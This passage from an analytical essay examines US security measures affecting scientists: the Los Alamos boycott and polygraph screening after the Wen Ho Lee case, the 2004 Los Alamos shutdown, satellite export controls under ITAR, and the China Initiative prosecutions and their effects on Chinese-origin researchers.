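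Chang attributed the drop to an unofficial boycott, and the formal one cannot have been the cause because it began a month later. Her earlier baseline looks too high. In the laboratory's figures for December 1997 to mid-1999, people from all the sensitive countries combined made up only 20% of those selected for its most prestigious postdoctoral posts. Including ethnic Chinese candidates with American or other passports would raise the Chinese share somewhat, but probably not to half. Chang also compared applicants in one year with finalists in others. If the figure of zero applicants is right, the drop was still dramatic, but the laboratory does not seem to have published a count to confirm it.

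Richard Mah, an associate director at Los Alamos, said that the boycott had greatly affected the laboratory's ability to hire Asian Americans, according to CBS News' *Wen Ho Lee Backlash At Weapons Labs*. His statement is more credible because the laboratory had little to gain from admitting this, but he gave no figures. The dispute also grew to include pay and promotion. *UC professor again urges Asian Americans to abstain from working at Lawrence* (Scharfenberg, 2002) reported that the boycott's leader, Ling-chi Wang of Berkeley, was still urging people to stay away in June 2002, after government auditors had found differences in pay at the weapons laboratories.

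The technology boom was also drawing scientists away. A senior government scientist earning $90,000 could make 50% more at a private company, often with stock options, according to HPCwire (2000). This could explain why the laboratories were losing people overall, but not why applications would fall much more steeply among Asian scientists than among others. Yearly application figures by ethnicity would help separate the two causes.

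### Polygraph screening

The Energy Department had long used polygraphs to investigate particular incidents. In March 1999 it began using them for routine screening, starting with about 800 people. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* describes how Congress then expanded the programme to 13,000 employees and later to more than 20,000, although Energy Secretary Bill Richardson had said testing 800 would be enough.

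The Lee case had already shown one danger of relying on polygraphs. In December 1998 the department's contractors tested Lee and reported, wrongly in the Senate committee's view, that he had passed. The FBI then nearly closed its investigation. Lee later told investigators that the missing tapes had been in his office on the day of the test.

Congress asked the department to take account of a scientific review, published as the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). A polygraph records heart rate, breathing and other bodily responses, which an examiner uses to judge whether a person is lying. But innocent people also react to frightening questions, so the examiner has to choose how strong a reaction counts as a failure. Lowering this threshold catches more spies but also flags more innocent people.

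The council worked through an example with 10,000 employees, of whom 10 are spies. It gave the test an accuracy index of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This was generous, since the council thought that real screening would be less accurate. With a threshold low enough to catch 80% of the spies, about 16% of innocent people also fail:

spies caught = 0.80 × 10 = 8

innocent people flagged = 0.16 × 9,990 ≈ 1,598

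Investigators would then have 1,606 suspects and no way to tell from the test which 8 were spies. Raising the threshold would cut the number of innocent suspects to 39, but most of the spies would pass.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Innocent employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Innocent employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
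| Chance that a person who fails is a spy | 0.5% | 4.9% |

The problem is mainly that spies are so rare. If the same test with the low threshold were given to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, it would flag 4,000 guilty people and about 800 innocent ones, so 83% of those who failed would be guilty. The American Polygraph Association cited studies, mostly of specific incidents, that found accuracy as high as 98%. Even if a screening test correctly classified 98% of both spies and innocent people, it would flag about 200 innocent employees to catch all or nearly all of the 10 spies.

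The department seems to have used something closer to the high threshold, because few of its employees failed. That spared most innocent people but meant the programme would miss most spies. The National Research Council accepted that the prospect of a test might still deter people from spying or prompt them to admit to breaches. It also warned that managers might relax other precautions, and that good scientists might leave or never apply for fear of a false result, though it did not measure how many had done so. It cited evidence that truthful members of stigmatised groups can react in ways that resemble lying, which would have worried Asian American staff after 1999.

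In September 2003 the department proposed cutting the number of jobs requiring lie-detector tests from about 20,000 to 4,500, according to Government Executive's *Fewer employees at Energy Department to undergo lie-detector tests* (2003). A 2006 rule ended screening without a specific cause, except for some random checks, and cut the number of people covered to between 2,000 and 2,500.

### The 2004 shutdown of Los Alamos

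In July 2004 Los Alamos reported two classified computer disks missing. Days later a laser partially blinded an undergraduate who was not wearing eye protection. On 16 July the director, Peter Nanos, halted all but critical activities at the laboratory. According to GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), laboratory officials said that in both cases employees had ignored procedures and then tried to cover up the incidents. Reportable safety, security and environmental incidents had also risen, from 81 in fiscal year 2002 to 98 in the year to June 2004.

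Nanos told the staff he did not care "how many people I have to fire" to stop them flouting the rules, according to *Is There Really a Cowboy Culture of Arrogance at Los Alamos?* (Holian 2004). Brad Holian, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos for 32 years, thought the accusation was unfair. The laboratory's rate of recordable injuries and illnesses had been lower than Livermore's and Sandia's for several years. But the federal manager on site told GAO that the safety culture was less rigorous than at other Energy Department facilities, and GAO described a long-standing attitude among staff that precautions were too cumbersome and not really necessary.

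The disks had never existed. Two employees had signed an inventory sheet listing the disks but had not taken an inventory, and Nanos said an honest sheet might have solved the mystery quickly, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly*. The laboratory fired both employees.

Los Alamos reopened in stages. Most office work and unclassified computing resumed by mid-August, but most of the riskiest work resumed between October and February, and some explosive tests remained under special supervision until May 2005. The laboratory estimated the cost at $121 million, while the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency Congress had created in 2000 to run the weapons complex, gave an upper limit of $370 million. GAO found neither figure accurate. The laboratory had not recorded how much time staff spent on the shutdown and had left out many support costs. The agency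 counted a whole unit as idle until its last activity resumed, although most of its staff might already have been back at work. Several weapons programmes missed interim deadlines, but their managers said almost all had caught up by the end of September 2005.

Holian predicted an exodus of young scientists and early retirements among older ones. Another Los Alamos scientist, Keinigs, described very low morale and a deepening divide. Congress had asked GAO about costs and schedules, not resignations, so the audit doesn't show whether Holian's prediction was right. Staff who worried about their pensions also had a separate reason to retire, because the government was opening the laboratory's management contract to competition.

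During the shutdown, staff identified more than 3,400 safety and security concerns, of which 430 needed fixing before work could resume. Some of these hazards might otherwise have gone unnoticed. But the count does not show that the threat of dismissal made people more willing to report problems, because staff found the concerns in reviews that every moderately or highly hazardous activity had to complete before it could restart. Managers had asked them to look for problems and set aside time for it, which is different from volunteering a mistake that might get them dismissed.

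Earlier events suggest that fear made people slower to report mistakes. In 2000, while Lee was in jail, Los Alamos employees waited three weeks to tell officials that two classified hard drives were missing. The drives were later found behind a copying machine. Nobody has established why the employees waited, but they had seen a colleague jailed on charges of mishandling secrets. The alleged cover-ups of 2004 also came after several years of stricter enforcement.

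Injury figures from the shutdown itself are less helpful. Holian (2005), in *Los Alamos Workers Debate the Lab's Safety, Morale, and Leadership*, noted that the rate was 2.0 per 100 person-years for January to June 2004 and 2.5 for January to September. If staff worked similar hours throughout, the rate for July to September alone would have been about 3.5. Holian blamed stress and the rush to meet artificial deadlines. But a single quarter can be misleading, and the rise could also reflect more careful reporting of minor injuries.

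By March 2005, Los Alamos had cut its stock of classified disks and other removable items to about 20,000, from more than 80,000 in 2003, and moved them into 20 central libraries, where security specialists counted them every day. This was one of the more promising changes, and it did not depend on punishment. Scientists had fewer disks to track themselves, so they were less tempted to sign for an inventory that nobody had taken. But the laboratory's security problems continued, and in 2006 a contract employee unlawfully removed classified information, the latest in a series of incidents spanning almost a decade, according to GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008).

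## Satellites under arms-export rules, 1999 to 2014

Congress set up the Cox committee, now best remembered for its findings on the weapons laboratories, to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. Before the committee finished, Congress put nearly all satellites, including scientific ones, under the same export rules as weapons. Much satellite work was unclassified, so nationality mattered more than clearance for researchers and engineers.

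### The Intelsat 708 crash

In 1988 President Reagan allowed American satellites to fly on Chinese rockets, which were much cheaper than Western ones. After the Tiananmen Square killings, each launch needed a presidential waiver, and armed guards watched the satellite until lift-off, according to *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (Hoffner 2020). In February 1996 a Long March 3B rocket carrying Intelsat 708, a communications satellite built by the American company Loral, veered off course and crashed near the launch site, killing at least six people.

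An insurance broker demanded an explanation of the crash before it would arrange cover for further launches, so the Chinese launch company set up a review committee with engineers from Loral, Loral's American rival Hughes and European firms, but nobody from the US government. Chinese engineers had blamed a broken wire in the rocket's guidance system. The review committee thought this did not fully explain the crash, named two other possible faults and recommended more tests. The Pentagon later concluded that this advice very likely led China to the true cause, according to the Cox committee's account in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007).

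Loral and Hughes had legitimate reasons to want the fault found, since they needed reliable launches and people lived near the launch site. But the technology that guides a satellite rocket can also guide a ballistic missile, and engineers can use better methods of tracing faults on both. The Pentagon judged that the companies had performed a "defense service" without a licence. Under ITAR, this means helping a foreign person to design, build, repair or operate a military item, and it covers advice as well as equipment. Hughes had also helped to analyse a Chinese launch failure in 1995. Loral, Lockheed Martin and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, eventually paid $65 million in fines over dealings with China, according to the Space Foundation's *ITAR and the U.S. Space Industry*.

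Several members of Congress blamed President Clinton for moving commercial communications satellites from the State Department's control to the Commerce Department's. That move does not explain the Intelsat 708 case well. The crash and the committee's report both came before the move was complete in October 1996, and the State Department never gave up control of rocket technology. The companies had broken an existing rule. The complaint fits the 1995 failure better, because investigators found that Commerce had authorised a transfer of technical data without consulting the State Department as it should have.

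### Sharing information about failures

Congress returned satellites to ITAR in a defence act of October 1998, and the change took effect on 15 March 1999. The Air Force Research Laboratory attributes the change to the Cox report, but the Cox committee finished its report after the act had passed.

From then on, an American company usually needed a Technical Assistance Agreement, a licence to exchange technical information, before it could discuss a satellite in detail with a foreign customer. The average wait for one rose from 52 days in 2003 to 106 days in 2006. The Pentagon could also require its own monitors at technical meetings, and wanted 45 days' notice if the meeting was abroad. One large company told the government that the monitoring rules prevented it from communicating quickly with customers when a satellite developed a fault. Another asked to stop submitting the same briefing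 about a fault ten times for ten customers. Companies also wanted permission to tell insurers what a rocket failure investigation had concluded without applying for a separate licence. Most satellite insurers were in London, so the licence requirement affected ordinary business with a close ally.

Pentagon monitors would probably have stopped the Intelsat 708 committee from sending its report to China, so the rules addressed a real danger. They also slowed the exchange of information that helps engineers avoid repeating a failure. The complaints are good evidence of delay, but they include no count of satellites that failed because a warning arrived late.

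### NSDD-189 and scientific satellites

The fundamental research exclusion originated in 1985, when officials feared that the Soviet Union was exploiting open American research and President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). The directive defined fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. Such research was to remain unrestricted as far as possible. If a university's work needed protection, the government was supposed to classify it instead of using export controls.

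The directive remained in force after 1999, and scientific satellites still qualified for the exclusion, but it was hard to apply in practice. The exclusion protects research that a university is free to publish. A team building a spacecraft also handles flight hardware and unpublished designs from commercial suppliers, and ITAR could apply to both. An astronomer who was free to publish all of a space telescope's findings might still need a licence before a Chinese student could work on its pointing system.

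House appropriators complained in 2001 that uncertainty about the rules had delayed vital research and that some universities had turned down contracts for fear of heavy penalties, according to AIP's *ITAR Regulation of Research Satellites Generates Concern* (2001). They did not say how many contracts. Congress had ordered the White House science office to get the rules clarified within 120 days, but the deadline passed without an answer. The Senate committee that repeated the order was also concerned about security and told NASA to report every year on the risk of illegal technology transfers. In 2002 the State Department introduced a limited exemption for universities working with allied countries.

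The rules could produce absurd results. In 1999 Thomas Zurbuchen, a Swiss physicist at the University of Michigan, was designing a sensor for a mission to Mercury. Because he was neither an American citizen nor a permanent resident, he was not allowed to see technical information that he had generated himself, according to GPS Daily's *USRA Points To Impact Of Export Controls On Space Research* (2009). He nevertheless stayed in the United States and later ran NASA's science programme.

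At a 2009 Aerospace States Association hearing on Capitol Hill, Zurbuchen said the rules were having a chilling effect on university space research. He also warned that students were losing the chance to build and fly instruments, because the number of small missions and experimental launches had fallen by more than 80% since the late 1970s. That decline began two decades before the 1999 transfer, so export controls can explain at most part of it.

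The best figures on universities come from a much larger government survey, described in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014). Among universities that used the export control system, 28% had changed their research spending because of the controls, compared with 9% of companies. Only 46 universities were in this group, so 28% is about 13. Some universities had dropped projects because they could not work with foreign universities or put non-citizens on the team. One said the rules had "completely eliminated" its ability to launch educational payloads on foreign rockets.

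### What companies reported

In early 2007 the Commerce Department sent a compulsory survey to 274 space companies and business units for the Air Force study, and 202 replied. They estimated that ITAR licensing had cost them $2.35 billion in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006. The estimated losses equalled about 1% of their total revenue but roughly 17% of their foreign sales. The State Department had denied only about 1% of licence applications, so most of the reported losses came from delays and conditions. The high response rate makes the survey more reliable than most, but the companies were estimating sales that never happened, and they had an interest in blaming a rule they wanted changed.

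Suppliers of simple parts and materials spent between 6% and 8% of their foreign sales on complying with export controls, while companies that sold complete satellites or services spent about 1%. Unlike large companies, many small ones could not afford specialists in the rules.

Several companies described effects on hiring. One prime contractor wrote, "After several experiences, we do not hire foreign nationals." If it meant this literally, it was also turning away permanent residents, whom ITAR allowed it to employ without a licence. Another said it hired foreign nationals only for rare skills it could not find among citizens, because employing one meant getting a licence, writing a technology control plan (a procedure for who may see what), changing buildings and computer networks, and escorting the employee. It also said that foreign nationals made up a growing share of engineering talent,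 and the first company said that qualified Americans were scarce. Even so, employment at the surveyed companies grew by 22% between 2003 and 2006, and none reported dismissing staff because of export controls.

The Space Foundation, which represents the industry, ran a survey in 2007. It received only 24 usable responses, from a non-random sample, and called the results "intuitive, non-statistical evidence". As in the Air Force study, smaller companies were more likely to report harm. Yet more than half of the respondents agreed that ITAR, as it then stood, protected national security. Their agreement carries some weight because they had little reason to defend the rules.

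Many critics feared that ITAR would drive small suppliers out of the industry and harm innovation. Kalliroi Landry, an Air Force major, tested this in a master's thesis, *Exploring the Effects of International Traffic in Arms Regulations Restrictions on Innovation* (2010). Landry interviewed 17 people from small companies, government and other space organisations, and reanalysed data from the 2007 survey. Nine interviewees said that ITAR raised costs, but seven said that it had little or no effect on innovation. Landry found no significant evidence of a direct effect, but warned of indirect harm if small suppliers left.

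In the thesis's figures for suppliers of simple parts, company-funded research fell from 24% of space sales in 2003 to 19% in 2006. But their sales rose from about $1.49 billion to $1.90 billion over the same years, so their research spending was at worst stagnant, at roughly $360 million a year. The survey has no figures from before 1999, and research spending doesn't measure how much innovation resulted.

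### Market share

Critics of the transfer most often cited the declining American share of the satellite market. Published figures for the decline range from 10 to 33 percentage points because they measure different things.

| Source | What it counts | American share before | American share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force Research Laboratory | Revenue from making satellites, including government ones | 63% (1996–1998) | 42% (2002–2006) |
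| Air Force Research Laboratory | Number of commercial communications satellites launched, in all orbits | 84% (1994–1998) | 65% (2002–2006) |
| Air Force Research Laboratory | Number of those in geostationary orbit only | 72% (1994–1998) | 62% (2002–2006) |
| The Space Review | Commercial communications satellite manufacturing | 83% (average before 1999) | 50% (by the mid-2000s) |

The figures for geostationary satellites are probably the fairest test of competitiveness, because European and American companies competed directly to build these large satellites, which stay above one point on the equator. The figures for all orbits include dozens of small satellites launched in the late 1990s for Iridium and Globalstar, two American telephone networks. Once those networks were in place, the American share would have fallen whatever the export rules were.

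The telecommunications slump of the early 2000s made this worse. Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt, and another American company, Teledesic, cancelled a large planned network. Hoffner considers the slump a key reason for the lost share. It explains the figures for all orbits well, because American manufacturers had dominated the market for such networks. It explains the geostationary figures less well, since a slump that hits every manufacturer equally shrinks the market without changing anyone's share.

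The timing also counts against ITAR as the main cause. Satellites are usually launched, and their revenue recorded, two or three years after they are ordered, so most of those launched in 1999 and 2000 must have been ordered before the transfer. Yet in 1999–2001 the American share had already dropped to 52% of revenue and 66% of geostationary launches, more than half of the total fall in each case. Many of the satellites in the earlier, more successful period were also ordered in the first half of the 1990s, when the State Department still controlled the export of most satellites.

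The American space industry was evidently also losing business for reasons that had little to do with licences. Foreign competitors were improving. European manufacturers introduced three new satellite "buses", the standard platforms that they adapt for each customer, in the five years before the 2007 report, while American companies had introduced none since 1999. European governments invested directly in their commercial manufacturers, and China launched its first navigation satellite in 2000. American rockets' share of the international commercial market, meanwhile, fell from 40% to 20%, which the Air Force study attributed mainly to price.

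The American share of revenue later recovered while satellites were still under ITAR. Hoffner found that it was returning to its earlier level by 2009 and reached 69% in 2013. These figures include government satellites, so a few expensive military launches could raise the share in a single year without any improvement in foreign sales. Even so, the recovery is hard to reconcile with the claim that ITAR was steadily destroying the industry.

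Individual contracts are better evidence that the rules did some damage. The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry* reports that Chinese operators stopped buying satellites subject to American controls after 1999 and placed more than six orders elsewhere. In 2003 the satellite operator Arabsat chose the European company Astrium over its usual supplier, Lockheed Martin, mainly because it feared that export rules would delay delivery. Telesat Canada also turned to Astrium after tiring of the paperwork. The essay estimates, based partly on conversations with satellite executives, that American manufacturers lost between $2.5 billion and $6 billion in all. They probably lost most of their Chinese business and some contracts with allies because of ITAR, but it seems unlikely that ITAR caused most of their decline in market share.

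### "ITAR-free" satellites

In the early 2000s the French company Alcatel began offering a satellite without any American parts that ITAR controlled. Its main advantage was that customers could launch it on a Chinese rocket, which ITAR effectively ruled out for American satellites. According to The Space Review, Alcatel's market share rose from about 10% in 1998 to more than 20% in 2004.

If the figures count satellites at launch, as is usual, the ITAR-free design must have contributed little to that growth, because the first ITAR-free satellite was launched in April 2005. The design also turned out to contain controlled parts. American suppliers, including Aeroflex of New York, had sold components for it without the necessary licences, and the State Department later fined them. Alcatel's successor, Thales Alenia Space, had abandoned the product by 2013.

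Components were probably a more lasting problem. A European manufacturer that used even one controlled American part needed American permission to resell the whole satellite, which gave it a reason to find another supplier. Companies told the Air Force study that the European Space Agency was paying for alternatives to American parts. For example, a French star tracker (a sensor that measures which way a spacecraft is pointing) was redesigned without American components after the agency spent a year studying the effects of ITAR. More than a third of the surveyed companies said ITAR-free products had affected them.

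### The reform of 2013 and 2014

President Obama ordered a review of export controls in 2009. Congress had moved satellites to ITAR by law, so the president needed its permission to move them back. Congress gave that permission in January 2013, and the main changes took effect in November 2014.

Commercial communications satellites, less powerful Earth-observation satellites, planetary probes and thousands of types of parts moved to the Commerce Department's EAR. Commerce licences were free, lasted four years by default and did not require a purchase order first. Many exports to NATO members and other close allies no longer needed a licence.

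Satellites with military or intelligence functions, the most capable Earth-observation satellites, launch services and a list of sensitive components stayed under ITAR. Helping a foreign company to analyse a launch failure remained a defence service, even if the satellite had moved to the EAR. The rules for China barely changed. Congress had made it a condition that no American component, however minor, could go there, even inside a foreign satellite. Foreign manufacturers that wanted to use Chinese rockets therefore still had to avoid American parts.

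The Commerce Department's survey of 3,780 organisations describes the industry in detail just before the reform. The department collected the answers between June 2012 and April 2013, so they cannot show whether the industry recovered afterwards. Of the 995 organisations that used the export control system, 35% said they had lost sales because of it. Their reported losses for 2009 to 2012 totalled between $988 million and $2 billion. The 2007 survey had found a larger loss over four years among far fewer respondents, which suggests the damage was already shrinking. But the later survey asked organisations to choose from ranges instead of giving a figure, so the totals are not strictly comparable.

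Many organisations misunderstood the rules, and 336 had avoided exporting products subject to ITAR, often because they found the rules too complicated. One large company refused to sell magnets to a Canadian satellite manufacturer because it could not be certain that the parts were not controlled, despite the manufacturer's assurance. Another 118 organisations reported harm from export controls although they did not currently use the system. Changing only the legal list will not necessarily bring such organisations back.

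Market share has also become a poor way to judge the reform, because SpaceX has launched thousands of its own American-built Starlink satellites since 2019. Those would have raised the American share of satellites launched, whatever the export rules were.

The National Academies' *Export Control Revisions and CubeSat Programs* (2015) gives more direct, though limited, evidence on small university programmes in the first year. It summarises an informal survey about CubeSats, miniature satellites that students often build, with replies from representatives of 12 universities, government centres and other organisations. One said they were now much more comfortable including international students, and another said their programme was no longer among the most closely watched on campus. Several welcomed the removal of routine data about a satellite's condition from ITAR control.

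Some programmes still kept foreign students away from all hardware and software. The law allowed written plans for giving them partial access, but few universities found these practical. Other programmes relied on the fundamental research exclusion and risked penalties if they had misapplied it. One respondent had avoided working with foreign nationals from the beginning and did not expect the new rules to change that, but admitted that American students could have benefited from the contact.

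## The China Initiative, 2018 to 2022: prosecutions, fear and departures

In November 2018 the Justice Department started the China Initiative, a programme of investigations and prosecutions that covered open university research as well as hacking, spying and the theft of company secrets. Prosecutors said that most of the academics they charged had hidden Chinese jobs, grants or affiliations from American funders, and few of these cases involved secrets.

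Unlike applicants for a clearance, researchers got no decision in advance. A professor could work openly with a Chinese university for years and then learn that prosecutors considered an omission from an old grant application to be fraud.

### Why the Justice Department started it

About 80% of American economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and about 60% of trade-secret cases had some link to China, according to the Department of Justice (2021). These percentages partly reflect where investigators chose to look. In 2020 the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, said the bureau had about 1,000 investigations into Chinese attempts to steal American technology. By April 2021 he counted about 2,000 economic espionage cases that led back to the Chinese government, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump's anti-spy 'China Initiative' is unraveling*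 (2021). An open investigation doesn't establish guilt, but some of the cases that reached court were serious. A jury convicted Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer, of trying to steal trade secrets. A scientist at an American petroleum company went to prison for taking information worth more than $1 billion, and two hospital researchers were imprisoned for selling secrets about children's diseases to China.

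Most of the known thefts were from companies. In *Racial Profiling Among Scientists of Chinese Descent*, Lee and Li cite an earlier study of 15 years of Economic Espionage Act prosecutions, in which only 3% of cases involved possible theft from academic institutions. Even so, the programme's original goals included a strategy against "non-traditional collectors", such as university researchers whom China might recruit to transfer technology.

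Funders also had good reason to ask about foreign ties. A professor who hides a second employer may have promised it the results of research funded by American taxpayers, or may be charging both for the same hours. China's Thousand Talents Program, begun in 2008, made this more likely because some recruits received salaries or grants in both countries. In 2021 a judge sentenced Song Guo Zheng, a rheumatologist at Ohio State University, to 37 months in prison for making false statements about such ties and ordered him to repay more than $3.4 million to the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

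### Counting the cases

The Justice Department never published a definition of a China Initiative case, so any count depends on how the person counting defines one. For *The US Crackdown on Chinese Economic Espionage Is a Mess*, published in MIT Technology Review, Guo, Aloe and Hao (2021) added cases from press releases and court records to the department's own online list and found 77 in total. Nearly 90% of the people charged were of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter of the defendants had been convicted, but many cases were still open, and some defendants were hackers in China who will probably never appear in a US court.

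APA Justice's *Watch Out for Unexplained Changes in the DOJ Online Report* lists 24 academics and government researchers, nine of whom (38%) had won an acquittal or dismissal by late 2021, with other cases still pending. In ordinary federal prosecutions, fewer than one defendant in ten avoids conviction. APA Justice, which campaigns for Asian American scientists, kept cases on its list after the Justice Department deleted them from its own in November 2021. At least seven of the deleted cases had ended in acquittal or dismissal, so a success rate calculated from the department's shortened list would be too high.

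Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, likewise report that about two dozen academic scientists faced criminal charges and about 150 were openly investigated. The outcomes varied widely, as these examples show.

| Scientist | Institution | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Turab Lookman | Los Alamos | Five years' probation and a $75,000 fine for a false statement to the Energy Department |
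| Anming Hu | University of Tennessee | Acquitted in September 2021 |
| Simon Ang | University of Arkansas | Pleaded guilty to lying to the FBI; prosecutors dropped the other 58 of 59 counts |
| Zhengdong Cheng | Texas A&M University | Pleaded guilty to false statements to NASA; 13 months in prison, already served, and a $20,000 fine |
| Mingqing Xiao | Southern Illinois University | A year's probation and a $600 fine for not reporting a Chinese bank account on his tax returns |
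| Franklin Tao | University of Kansas | Convicted by a jury on four counts; judges later overturned all four |

Arnold & Porter's *Uncertain Future for China Initiative After It Closes Two Cases* (2022) describes Ang's plea, and Thomas's *'China Initiative' Prosecutions Winding Down* (2022) reports how Cheng's and Xiao's cases ended. Tao's case lasted longest. The trial judge threw out three fraud convictions in 2022 because prosecutors had not shown that he schemed to take anything of value from his funders or his university. In July 2024 an appeals court voided his last conviction, for a false statement, according to ABC News' *Court voids last conviction of Kansas researcher*. The court found too little evidence that his omission had mattered to the funders.

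A false statement to a funder is generally a crime only if it could have influenced the funder's decision, a requirement lawyers call materiality. Prosecutors could often prove that a scientist had left something off a form, but they found it harder to prove that the omission could have influenced the agency's decision.

### Gang Chen

Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), studies how heat moves through materials. He came to the United States from China at 25 and became a citizen in 2000. By 2019 he had heard about enough prosecutions to decide against a sabbatical in China. He described what happened next in a New York Times interview, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser published as *'In the end, you're treated like a spy,' says MIT scientist*.

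At 6:30 a.m. on 14 January 2021, 10 to 20 federal agents came to Chen's house and took him away in handcuffs. Prosecutors accused him of concealing seven Chinese affiliations when he applied for $2.7 million in Energy Department grants. MIT put him on paid leave, which barred him from entering the campus or contacting its employees. His five or six research projects faltered, and his 15 postdoctoral researchers moved to other groups.

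MIT paid for Chen's defence, and more than 200 of its faculty signed a letter saying that his ties to China were a matter of public record, according to the National Academies' *Case against U.S. Engineering Professor Gang Chen Is Dismissed* (2022). Prosecutors later suggested dropping the charges if he would acknowledge some links to China, none of them illegal. His lawyer urged him to consider this seriously because any trial is a risk. Chen refused, partly because he feared that prosecutors would ask him about his colleagues.

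The government dropped the case against Chen on 20 January 2022. *Statement from U.S. Attorney Rachael S. Rollins* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, 2022) explains that prosecutors had received new information about whether the alleged omissions were material and could no longer prove their case. Chen had not been obliged to disclose the affiliations. According to AIP, he said the prosecutors' theory could have applied to thousands of professors who had not listed every routine activity with a foreign institution.

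Colleagues invited Chen to join funded projects as soon as he returned, but he declined. In August 2025 he told The Daily Northwestern (2025) that he had changed his line of research and stopped applying for federal money. The government therefore lost the later work of a scientist it had wanted to fund, although it never proved that he had done anything wrong. The loss to science as a whole was smaller, since Chen was still publishing and his former postdocs had found other groups.

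### Charles Lieber

Charles Lieber, the head of Harvard's chemistry department, was a different kind of defendant, a white American whom a jury convicted. Agents arrested him in January 2020, and prosecutors accused him of lying to federal authorities about his part in the Thousand Talents Program and of failing to report income from Wuhan University of Technology. When Chen read the accusations, his reaction was "Wow, he did that?", and he saw no parallel with his own position.

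In December 2021 the jury found Lieber guilty on all six counts, which covered false statements, false tax returns and failure to report a Chinese bank account. Unlike Chen, he had received a large personal income from a Chinese university and denied it when investigators asked. Prosecutors never charged him with sharing secrets. In 2023 a judge sentenced him to the two days he had already spent in jail, six months of house arrest and a $50,000 fine.

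Lieber's conviction is good evidence that some scientists did hide important foreign ties. It is less clear that prosecuting him kept much knowledge out of China, since in 2025 he became a professor at Tsinghua University's graduate school in Shenzhen.

### Why the Justice Department ended it

Matthew Olsen, the head of the department's National Security Division, ended the programme on 23 February 2022 after a review of about three months. In *Countering Nation-State Threats*, Olsen (2022) said that genuine security concerns had driven the department's work and that China remained a greater threat than any other country. But he said that grouping cases under a "China" label had encouraged the belief that the department applied a lower standard to people with Chinese ties. He also acknowledged complaints that the grant cases were creating "a chilling atmosphere" for scientists. In future,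 the department would include China in a broader strategy that also covered Russia, Iran and North Korea.

Some of the rules changed along with the name. Olsen's division would supervise academic cases and consider whether there was evidence of intent, materiality and a connection to national or economic security. Scientists who voluntarily corrected old disclosures would be less likely to face charges. Xie and colleagues nevertheless argue that only the name ended, and prosecutors took Tao to trial the following month.

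Some members of Congress wanted the programme back. In September 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to create a similar "CCP Initiative", named after the Chinese Communist Party, but the Senate did not take it up. In a 2025 report on a spending bill, the House Appropriations Committee called for the programme's revival.

### What scientists of Chinese origin feared

Xie and colleagues surveyed scientists between December 2021 and March 2022, as the programme was ending. They worked with the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group founded in response to Chen's case. The forum asked its 55 members and 11 professional associations to forward a link to Chinese American academics, and 1,304 university researchers gave usable answers. Nobody knows how many people received the link, so the response rate can't be calculated.

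In the most quoted result, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers in the United States. This combines 51% who said they felt unsafe with 21% who were unsure. In addition, 42% were afraid of conducting research, 65% worried about collaborating with China and 35% felt unwelcome. Because of the political climate, 34% of the whole sample had considered not applying for federal grants, as had 45% of those who had held such grants before. Sixty-one percent had thought about leaving the country, and Asia was about as popular a destination as the rest of the world. Yet 89% still wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

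Of the people who wanted to avoid federal grants, 84% feared legal liability for a mistake on a form, and 66% worried that their Chinese collaborations would put them under suspicion. Clearer forms and a safe way to correct mistakes might therefore have relieved much of the fear. Of the respondents who answered a question about university advice, 80% said their university had encouraged collaboration with China before 2018, but only 3% said it still did.

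The people worst affected had the most reason to answer the survey, and everyone could guess what the forum hoped to find. Xie and colleagues warn that both problems would exaggerate the harm. They also compared their respondents with Chinese-born academic scientists in a large government survey. Engineers and computer scientists, who were among the most fearful, made up 35% of their sample but 18% of the government's. Their sample was also much older, which may have lowered the share who considered leaving, because junior faculty were more likely to do so than full professors.

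A smaller University of Michigan survey is a useful check on the forum's results because 32% of the 927 people invited replied. Slightly more of its respondents felt unsafe (59%), but fewer had considered avoiding federal grants (28%) or moving to Asia (32%, against 46% in the forum's survey). The fear seems to have been real and common, but the forum's survey probably overstates how many people considered leaving.

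Respondents who had been insulted outside work were also more likely to think of leaving. The survey took place during the pandemic, when attacks on Asian Americans had increased, and 83% of respondents reported such insults in the past year. Fear of conducting research still predicted thoughts of leaving after Xie and colleagues adjusted for the insults. However, a single survey taken at one time cannot establish that the China Initiative caused the fear.

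Lee and Li included a comparison group in their study, which they conducted with the University of Arizona and the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans. In mid-2021 they invited all 14,247 scientists with Chinese surnames at 83 leading American universities to take part, along with an equal number of randomly chosen colleagues. Those invited included graduate students and postdocs as well as faculty. The analysis compares 658 people who identified themselves as Chinese, whatever their citizenship, with 782 who did not.

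| | Chinese | Non-Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Felt considerable fear or anxiety about US government surveillance | 51% | 12% |
| Felt that the US government racially profiled them | 42% | 9% |
| Had limited communication with collaborators in China (recent collaborators only) | 41% | 13% |
| Had ended or suspended a collaboration early (recent collaborators only) | 20% | 12% |
| Said that FBI investigations or the China Initiative had affected their plans to stay (foreign citizens only) | 42% | 7% |

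The respondents in the table all lived through the same pandemic and worked at the same kind of university, so those conditions alone cannot explain gaps this large. Among the Chinese respondents, 40% of those with American citizenship feared surveillance, compared with 56% of those without it.

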